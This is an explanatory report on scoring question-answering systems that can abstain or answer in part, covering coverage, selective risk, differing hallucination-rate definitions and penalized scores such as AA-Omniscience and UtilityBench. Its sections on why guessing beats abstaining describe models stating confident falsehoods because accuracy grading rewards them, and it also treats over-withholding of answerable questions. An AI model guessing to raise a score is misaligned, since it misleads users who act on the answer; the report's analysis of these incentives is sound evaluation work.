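# Scoring systems that can abstain or answer in part: unsupported claims against usable output

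## What these systems produce and what can be counted

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Most current systems run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Some answer only from what the model learned in training. Others first search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Both kinds make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, so developers have built systems that can decline a question, answer part of it, or drop statements they cannot support.

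Researchers studied abstention decades before language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest on classifiers with a reject option, which are programs that sort cases into categories but may decline doubtful ones. They give medical diagnosis as an example.

Judging such a system requires measuring both how much of its output is wrong or unsupported and how much usable content reaches the user. A system can easily score well on one measure while doing badly on the other. For example, a system that never answers makes no errors but gives the user nothing usable. In a less extreme case from *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), the model with the highest share of correct statements covered only 46% of the relevant facts.

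### Abstentions and partial answers

An abstention is a response that does not attempt an answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One example question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup (Wout Weghorst). "I don't know the answer to that question" is an abstention, and so is advice to look it up online.

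A partial answer gives some of what the user wanted and withholds the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires, and whether the student's grade average is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the degree and the test score. A good reply answers those two questions and states that the assistant cannot determine whether the grade average is high enough.

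Partial answers can also be complete but less precise, such as "dog" instead of "golden retriever", an example from *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026). In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) grade "25" as partially correct when the reference answer is a heating value of 24.8 and the question requires one decimal place.

Scoring rules differ on whether a partial answer must disclose its gap. Mohammadi accepts silence about the uncovered part as readily as "I don't know". *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), a test of systems whose access rights hide some of the documents, counts a partial answer as safe only if it makes the missing evidence explicit. Mohammadi's rule suits a count of unsupported claims, because silence adds none. The stricter rule suits a count of misleading answers, because silence may leave the student thinking that the grade average is not an issue.

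Hedged replies are harder to classify. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classes "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. This report counts it as an attempt, because the user still gets an answer. Wei and colleagues likewise mark a wrong answer as wrong however tentative its wording. They also mark a reply as wrong if it names both Weghorst and a teammate who did not score in open play. Under the later grading rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a hedged reply that lists several candidates and commits to none counts as no attempt. A change of rubric can therefore turn some of a system's errors into abstentions without any change in its behaviour.

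### Five outcomes for a question

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Right | The system answered in full and correctly |
| Wrong | The system gave an incorrect answer, or answered a question that has no correct answer |
| Partly right | The system gave some of the correct answer, or a correct but less precise one |
| Proper abstention | The system declined and had no correct answer to give |
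| Over-withholding | The system declined something it could have answered correctly from what it had |

An evaluator can usually identify the first three by comparing the response with a reference answer. Telling a proper abstention from over-withholding is harder because it depends on what the system would have answered. As a shortcut, evaluators usually label the questions instead. Wen and colleagues divide questions into those a system should answer and those on which it should abstain, and define over-abstention as the share of answerable questions the system declined. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same fraction.

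That fraction overstates over-withholding because it also counts questions the system would have got wrong, and declining those helps the user. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, yet the best of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested got only 42.7% of them right. Suppose a system declines 20 answerable questions and gets 5 right when the evaluator forces it to answer them. Over-withholding is then about 5, but the formula gives 20. The problem shrinks when the evaluator supplies the evidence. Mohammadi knows in advance which parts of each question the material covers, so any covered part left unanswered is clearly over-withholding.

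Wrong answers also come in two kinds, which may need different remedies. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates a wrong answer to a sound question from any answer to a question that nobody should answer as posed, such as one with a false premise. Across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, measures of output confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well, scoring 0.64 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same measures barely distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67). A system that abstains whenever its confidence is low will withhold some of its wrong answers but still answer many unanswerable questions, so the two kinds of error are worth counting separately.

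### False, unsupported and irrelevant

These three properties often occur together, and evaluators often treat them as one. A medical example in *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) shows how they differ. The question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the reference answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats. The system retrieves a passage that mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category.

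"Lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia" is a true claim, but the supplied evidence does not support it because nothing in the passage specifies the inherited form. "Lovastatin treats asthma" is false. "US regulators approved lovastatin in 1987" is true, and a fuller passage might well support it, but it is irrelevant to the question.

A claim is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't address it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls the first kind refuted and the second ungrounded, and only ungrounded claims have a fair chance of being true. A supported claim can also be false. For example, the immigration and admissions rules in Mohammadi's reference material change over time, so a system can faithfully repeat a rule that no longer applies.

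An answer can contain many more unsupported claims than false ones. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) splits a small Llama model's long answers to 76 questions into 1,782 claims. Of these, 90.5% were labelled true, 6.2% false and 3.3% unverifiable, while 62.6% were labelled as lacking support in the retrieved Wikipedia passages. Even if every false or unverifiable claim was also unsupported, at least 53% of all claims were both true and unsupported, about 85% of the unsupported total. Another language model produced most of these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. The choice of questions also makes a large gap more likely, because a model can state many true things about how solar power works that three short passages leave out.

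The counts of false and unsupported answers also differ in the lovastatin study, where each response is a single answer. Its questions were multiple choice, with five diseases and a "not enough information" option. When the page named only the disease family, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right disease 26.5% of the time, picked a wrong one 18.1% of the time and declined the rest. The rate of false answers was therefore 18.1%, but the rate of unsupported answers was 44.6%, because the page didn't give enough information to support even the correct choices.

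Which count to use depends on what the system is for. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that falsehood matters most, and that seems right for general factual questions with reliable reference answers. Counting unsupported claims is better when the system is meant to answer from particular documents. Mohammadi points out that in admissions or immigration advice, a figure the model states confidently from its training may be out of date or wrong for the user's case, and the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source. Some evaluators report both counts. In tests with the evidence removed, *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) reports the share of inputs on which the system answered anyway, including answers that happened to be correct, and separately the share on which it answered wrongly.

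Irrelevance matters mainly for usable output. A true, well-supported remark that does not bear on the question should not count toward it. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) comes close to measuring this by separating the claims that make up the final answer from the explanatory claims around them. Its proposed method scored higher than wordier methods on support across the full output, largely because it made fewer unsupported side remarks. The paper does not conclude that the method's individual claims are more reliable.

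### Whole responses, parts and claims

An evaluator also has to decide what to count. Grading the whole response gives each question one grade, which works well for SimpleQA's short questions with single answers but less well for longer replies. *Orbit AI* (2026) notes that a response can contain both the expected answer and unsupported claims. A single grade can reflect only one of these.

Counting by part suits questions like the student's. Mohammadi gives each part its own verdict. One of the possible verdicts is for a part that the system answers correctly from the material but adds an unsupported claim to, even if that claim is true. A smaller unit is the single claim, a statement that a checker can assess by itself. The sentence "The heart pumps blood through the body and regulates oxygen supply to tissues" contains two claims.

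The unsupported share depends heavily on the unit counted. Suppose the admissions assistant makes four claims about the degree and the test score, all supported by its material, and then invents a minimum grade average. The unsupported share is 1 of 1 by response, 1 of 3 by part and 1 of 5 by claim. If the assistant adds five accurate claims from the material about campus housing, the share by claim drops to 1 of 10, even though the student is no better off.

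The evaluator fixes the number of questions and parts before the test begins, but the number of claims depends on how much the system writes. A count of claims also misses omissions, because it includes only what the system stated.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of errors among those answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give versions for a finite test set. For m questions, let g be 1 if the system answers a question and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, adding up over all m questions:

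coverage = (sum of g) / m

selective risk = (sum of ℓ × g) / (sum of g)

Multiplying by g removes every abstention from the error count. If a system answers nothing, selective risk is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The same formulas work for parts of questions, with m as the number of parts. They can also cover partly right answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener allow ℓ to be anything from 0 to 1, so an evaluator might count "25" in place of "24.8" as half an error, though the formulas don't determine what the fraction should be.

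Many papers report 1 minus selective risk under another name, such as "correct given attempted" in SimpleQA, "reliable accuracy" in the survey by Wen and colleagues and "precision" in the lovastatin study. In the lovastatin study, the Qwen model had coverage of about 16% and selective risk of about 15% on pages that named neither the disease nor its family. On pages that named only the family, coverage rose to about 45% and selective risk to about 41%. The two groups contained different questions, so the pages do not account for the whole gap. But when Rayeed and colleagues edited pages for the same questions, inserting the family name lowered abstention by 17.4 percentage points compared with deleting the sentence.

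The rest of this report uses two imaginary systems, each facing the same 100 questions. System A answers everything. System B abstains on 30.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100/100 = 100% | 40/100 = 40% |
| System B | 56 | 14 | 30 | 70/100 = 70% | 14/70 = 20% |

System B's answers are wrong half as often as System A's, and it leaves 30 users without an answer. A single accuracy figure would count those 30 abstentions as errors. Coverage and selective risk measure abstentions and errors separately, but neither shows how many of the 30 abstentions were proper and how many were on questions System B could have answered correctly.

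## Why one accuracy figure hides the trade-off

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. System A therefore ranks above System B, with 60% to 56%, although it gave 40 wrong answers and System B gave 14.

Suppose System B is System A with a filter that withholds 30 answers. The filter must then have removed 4 right answers and 26 wrong ones. Losing the 4 right answers lowers accuracy by 4 points, and withholding the 26 wrong ones does not change it. Whether the filter is worth having depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which accuracy does not measure.

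Leaving partial answers aside, a system can answer each question rightly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Accuracy gives only the share of questions answered rightly, so a system with 60% accuracy may have answered the other 40% wrongly, abstained on all of them, or done some of each. Higher accuracy leaves less room for hidden errors, since a system with 95% accuracy can have answered at most 5% of questions wrongly.

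### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading an abstention is never the best reply. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. It rests on these premises:

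1. The grader gives every response either 1 or 0.
2. Every abstention gets 0.
3. At least one possible answer gets 1.
4. The number of possible answers is finite.
5. The system knows these rules but not which answer is right. It assigns each answer some probability of being right, and those probabilities may be badly off.
6. The best reply is the one with the highest expected score, meaning the average score those probabilities predict.

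By premise 3, at least one of the answers must be right, so their probabilities add up to at least 1. By premise 4, there are finitely many answers, so at least one has a probability p above zero. Any such answer has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

Guessing can have only a tiny advantage over abstaining. OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday in its web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses scores higher. This also applies to models that search documents first, because a guess still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

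A test designer can avoid this conclusion by making one of its premises false. Penalizing wrong answers does this for premise 1, and premise 2 is false for questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues cite a test of social bias in which two people flee a bombing and the question asks who probably planted the bomb. The description gives no grounds for choosing either person, so the answer key lists "I don't know".

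### What common benchmarks reward

The proof matters in practice only if influential tests satisfy its premises. Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, taken from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave "I don't know" no credit:

- four tests made up wholly or largely of multiple-choice questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard)
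- two mathematics tests (Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH)
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows written instructions
- SWE-bench, which tests software repairs
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing falsehoods. This is inferred from the rubric, as the survey did not test how abstentions are graded.

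The survey covers a small sample of leaderboards chosen for their influence. One of the four, HELM Capabilities, belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests allow "I don't know", including the bias test with the bombing question. The survey supports a claim about the scores that get the most attention, which developers are also most likely to try to raise.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a method that reduces errors would lower the accuracy score. They had four models answer the SimpleQA questions, first without a consistency check and then with one. For the check, each model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

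| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check reduced accuracy for all four models, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would reject it every time, even for GPT-5, where it cut errors by 30 points and right answers by 7. Gemini 3 Pro lost more right answers for each error avoided, because about a third of the answers the check withheld were right.

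The experiment shows what accuracy would favour, but not that developers have trained models to guess because of it. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores guide the choice of training data and methods throughout development. That is plausible, but their paper does not document a developer dropping an error-reducing method because it lowered accuracy.

### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

OpenAI's own results from 2025 include a pair of models much like Systems A and B. Both are small models, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the figures illustrate the problem and say little about current systems. OpenAI reports these SimpleQA results for o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, which its article calls gpt-5-thinking-mini:

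| Model | Right (accuracy) | Wrong (error rate) | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scored 2 points higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI still released the newer model, so a lower accuracy score on one test does not always prevent a release.

When Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, by a wider margin. It answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining more often and does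 not show that it knew less.

The second run also gives a rough measure of how often GPT-5-mini abstained when it could have answered correctly. When told to guess, it abstained on 1.5% of the questions, down from 63.2%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, only around 9% of the newly attempted questions came out right, so most of its abstentions had avoided a wrong answer.

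### Why an error rate alone is no better

If an evaluator ranked systems on errors instead, a system that never answers would come first.

A model can have a low error rate because it declines most questions. Among the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest error rate, at 19.3% of all questions, but it declined 75.0% and got only 5.7% right. OpenAI's o1-preview had an error rate of 48.1% and got 42.7% right. A user who relied on the error rate would pick Claude 3 Sonnet, which gave less than a seventh as many correct answers as o1-preview.

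Accuracy among answered questions, which is 1 minus selective risk, reveals Claude 3 Sonnet's weakness, since only 22.9% of its attempts were right, against 47.0% for o1-preview. But a system can raise this figure by answering only the easiest questions. A System C that answered only the 10 easiest of the 100 questions and got them all right would score 100%, ahead of System B's 80% and System A's 60%, but it would give the user 46 fewer right answers than System B. Its score would also be unstable, because with only 10 answers, a single mistake would lower it by 10 points.

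Less extreme reversals occur in practice. In the same 2024 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.5% of its attempts right, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o attempted nearly everything and answered more questions correctly overall, 38.2% against 28.9%, but it also gave many more wrong answers. Both rankings are valid, because the first measures how reliable a model's answers are and the second measures how many correct answers it supplies.

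### What "hallucination rate" divides by

Many published results give a "hallucination rate", which sounds like a single measure. Evaluators divide the number of wrong answers by at least three different totals:

| System | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% | 40/40 = 100% |
| System B | 14/100 = 14% | 14/70 = 20% | 14/44 = 32% |
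| o4-mini | 75/100 = 75% | 75/99 = 76% | 75/76 = 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26/100 = 26% | 26/48 = 54% | 26/78 = 33% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that a question ends in a wrong answer. Dividing it by answered questions gives selective risk. The last column leaves out the questions the system answered correctly and shows how often it gave a wrong answer on the rest.

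That last rate can be very high even for a very good system. If a system answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right, its one error is 1% of all questions and 1% of answers, but 100% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Any system that never abstains scores 100% on this definition unless it makes no errors. The rate describes how a system behaves when it lacks the right answer, so a reader also needs the system's accuracy to work out how often it makes errors.

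OpenAI and the testing company Artificial Analysis divide by different totals when they calculate hallucination rates. The rates of 26% and 75% in the system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model's tests (OpenAI's *GPT-5*), are shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers, so a partial answer lowers the rate by adding to the total without counting as wrong.

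The choice of definition makes a large difference for current models. On the same Artificial Analysis page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions. The company's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. Those made up only 21% of Fable's responses, so its rate is roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the page, 8%, so it was wrong on at most 8% of all questions. The two models are at most about 12 points apart in errors as a share of all questions, but nearly 50 points apart in hallucination rate.

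The hallucination rate can also rise while the overall score improves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the share of right answers must have grown by 7 points more than the share of wrong ones.

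Even specialist coverage can confuse which total a rate is divided by. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the AA-Omniscience rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Those figures cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to more than 100%. If the rate is instead 88% of the 46% that were not correct, the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of questions, which fits its reported net score of 13.

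The unit counted can change as well as the total. In tests on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI defined "hallucination rate" as the percentage of factual claims that contain an error. This rate was 26% lower for gpt-5-main, a version of GPT-5, than for the older GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major factual error was 44% lower. The drop in hallucinations could therefore be reported as about a quarter or nearly half, depending on the measure.

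### When plain accuracy is enough

Accuracy is a sensible measure when a wrong guess does no harm. Someone stuck on a crossword, for example, may welcome any suggestion that fits. Jackson and colleagues argue that made-up facts are never acceptable, but that in work such as coding new features, an attempt that may fail is still useful. Kalai and colleagues partly disagree and would have SWE-bench reward a model for admitting doubt. The disagreement depends largely on what happens to a bad attempt. Letting the model try does little harm if a programmer's automatic tests reliably catch faulty repairs, but a faulty repair that gets through can do more damage than no repair.

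The same reasoning applies wherever someone checks answers before using them, provided that checking takes little time, which it often doesn't. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tools saved, and that overworked staff are likely to cut corners. It also reports that the *New York Times* found invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, so errors can survive even when the author has good reason to look for them.

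The work of checking answers also affects the comparison between the two imaginary systems. A user who checks everything from System A makes 100 checks to find 60 right answers. With System B, 70 checks yield 56. System A's 4 extra right answers therefore take 30 more checks, or 7.5 each. The difference is larger between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives 2 more right answers but 51 more answers to check. The extra checking may be worthwhile when a test suite does it in seconds, but a lawyer who has to look up every citation by hand would probably prefer the model that abstains.

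## Pricing errors against abstentions in one score

One score can rank systems that abstain if it charges for wrong answers. Let R be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones, N the number of questions and L the error penalty:

U = (R − L × W) / N

A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. At L = 0, the score is plain accuracy. At L = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones.

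The penalty also determines when a system should answer. Suppose its best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is:

p − L × (1 − p) = (1 + L) × p − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the answer threshold t. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but this is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.

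In this rule, p is the actual chance of being right, which may differ from the system's confidence. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, each one loses an average of 0.6 points at L = 3, although 90% confidence implied a gain.

### Chow's rule and exam marking

The rule is much older than language models. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, credit Chow with formalizing the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's 1970 paper assigns a cost to each outcome. A classifier should reject a case when its probability of being right is below

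1 − (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right)

With losses of 0 for rejecting, −1 for a correct answer and L for an error, this becomes 1 − 1/(1 + L), or L/(1 + L).

Some exams use the same kind of score. Until 2016 the SAT, a US college admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That put the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and gained by guessing. India's medical entrance exam, NEET, gives 4 marks for a right answer and takes off 1 for a wrong one. The threshold is again 20%, but the questions have four options, so even a blind guess slightly raises the expected score.

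Exam penalties of this size cancel out luck but don't measure the harm a wrong answer does, so they are a poor guide for systems that give advice. On a question about someone's birthday, with 365 possible answers, a penalty of 1/364 would make a blind guess worthless on average, but a user who acts on a wrong date may lose far more than that penalty reflects.

### The same score on other scales

Some evaluators prefer to reward abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. With N − R − W abstentions, the average score is:

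(R + t × (N − R − W)) / N = t + (1 − t) × U

For any fixed t, this score equals U times a positive number, plus a constant, so it ranks systems in the same order. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to deducting 3 points for an error.

Terven and colleagues use a third scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention earns 0. This is U divided by 1 + L, and it connects the score to coverage and selective risk:

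U / (1 + L) = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

The formula follows from multiplying the share of right answers, coverage × (1 − selective risk), by 1 − t and the share of wrong answers, coverage × selective risk, by −t, then adding the two products. A system scores above zero only if the accuracy of its answers exceeds the threshold t. Coverage then multiplies the gain or loss.

The choice of scale matters when an evaluator averages over several penalties. At L = 9, U can fall to −9, so the results at L = 9 could swamp those at L = 1. Terven and colleagues use a scale on which no score falls below −1. They averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85% when they tested a separate program that decides which of a model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, this program raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a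 filter based on the model's own confidence. On a second question set, it also beat the filter but scored lower on average than a system that never answers.

### Systems A, B and C at four prices

The two imaginary systems change places as the penalty rises. System C, which answers only the 10 easiest questions, is included for comparison.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
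| System A (60 right, 40 wrong) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| System B (56 right, 14 wrong) | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.70 |
| System C (10 right, 0 wrong) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System A has 4 more right answers than System B and 26 more wrong ones, so the two tie when 26 × L = 4, or L is about 0.15. At higher values of L, System B leads. If System B is System A with a filter, the filter withheld 30 answers, of which 4 (13%) were right, and this matches the threshold at L = 0.15. A filter improves the score when the percentage of right answers among those it withholds is below the threshold.

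System A scores below always abstaining when L exceeds 1.5, and System B does when L exceeds 4. These penalties correspond to thresholds of 60% and 80%, which are the two systems' accuracies on the questions they answer. System C overtakes System B at L of about 3.3. Any of the three systems can therefore rank first, depending on L.

One system wins at every price only if it has more right answers than its rival and no more wrong ones. If it has the same number of right answers and fewer wrong ones, it ties at L = 0 and wins at every higher price. In all other cases where the counts differ, one system has both more right and more wrong answers, and the ranking flips at this price:

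L = (difference in right answers) / (difference in wrong answers)

o4-mini and GPT-5-mini break even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2/49 (about 0.04) of the credit for a right one. GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested has a higher break-even penalty, about 0.23 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro.

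### AA-Omniscience sets the price at 1

AA-Omniscience is the best-known current benchmark that penalizes errors. The original version, by Jackson and colleagues, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Models answered without documents or search tools. The instructions said that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, but did not mention a penalty or a threshold.

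The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions. This is U at L = 1, multiplied by 100, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Partly correct answers earn 0, the same as abstentions. Answering "25" instead of 24.8 therefore scores no better than abstaining, even though an engineer might find the rounded figure useful. The grading instructions also don't clearly separate correct answers from partly correct ones. They accept "100.2 million" where the reference is "100 million", but class "28.1 million" as partly correct where the reference is 28, so whether a close answer earns the full point depends on which example the grading model follows.

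Multiplying the benchmark's hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not fully correct gives the share of wrong answers, which makes it possible to score the 2025 models at another price:

| Model (2025) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 19 |
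| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 14 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-5 with fewer than half as many correct answers. At L = 0.5, GPT-5 would rank above Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and, by a small margin, Grok 4. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error. They add that no model abstained on every question, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

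The abstaining system's fourth place follows directly from the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of these models did more harm than good on these questions, and not answering would have been better. Halving the penalty makes sense if errors are less harmful than that, but not just because the abstaining system ranks too high. Its rank also depends on how hard the questions are. Adding easy ones would lift most models above zero and leave the abstaining system's score unchanged, so a negative score on a deliberately hard test does not mean a model does more harm than good in everyday use.

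### The current leaders at other prices

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. The company says the new version has 3,000 questions and that its scores are not comparable with the original ones, because it removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published and added new ones. It now calls the index the Net Score, and a wrong answer still subtracts as much as a correct one adds.

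Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current results from Artificial Analysis. The table compares it with three models covered in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, the scores at L = 3 and L = 9, and Claude Opus 5.5's share of right answers are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
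| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17.3% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Rounding could shift the scores at L = 3 by several points, so Fable, Carbon and Argon are effectively tied there. At L = 9, Argon leads clearly and both Claude models do worse than a system that never answers. Fable beats Opus 5.5 at every penalty because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The models were not told about a penalty of 3 or 9, and might have abstained more if they had been.

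Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, but with a different formula: accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Under this formula, a model's index can fall when it replaces an abstention with a right answer. Suppose Fable did this on one question in every hundred. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. Its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. That would subtract 0.14 points, for a net loss of 0.04. The Net Score would rise by 1, and U would not fall either, however heavily it penalizes errors.

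### UtilityBench gives each question its own price

A single price treats a wrong drug dose like a wrong software version number. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, set a separate cost for each of 15,000 questions. Half of these have answers and come from 17 existing datasets. The other half have no proper answer, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. A response earns or loses points as follows:

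| | Question with an answer | Question without one |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Abstention | −2 | +1 |

L differs from question to question. The charge of 2 applies to abstaining on an answerable question, since the user may then have to turn to customer support or another system. If C stands for that charge, answering an answerable question pays when p − L × (1 − p) is at least −C, which gives:

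p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

Penalizing every abstention by C lowers the confidence threshold for answering, and has the same effect as reducing the penalty for a wrong answer from L to (L − C)/(1 + C). At UtilityBench's average error penalty of 5.1, the abstention penalty of 2 reduces the effective error penalty on an answerable question to about 1, the value used in AA-Omniscience.

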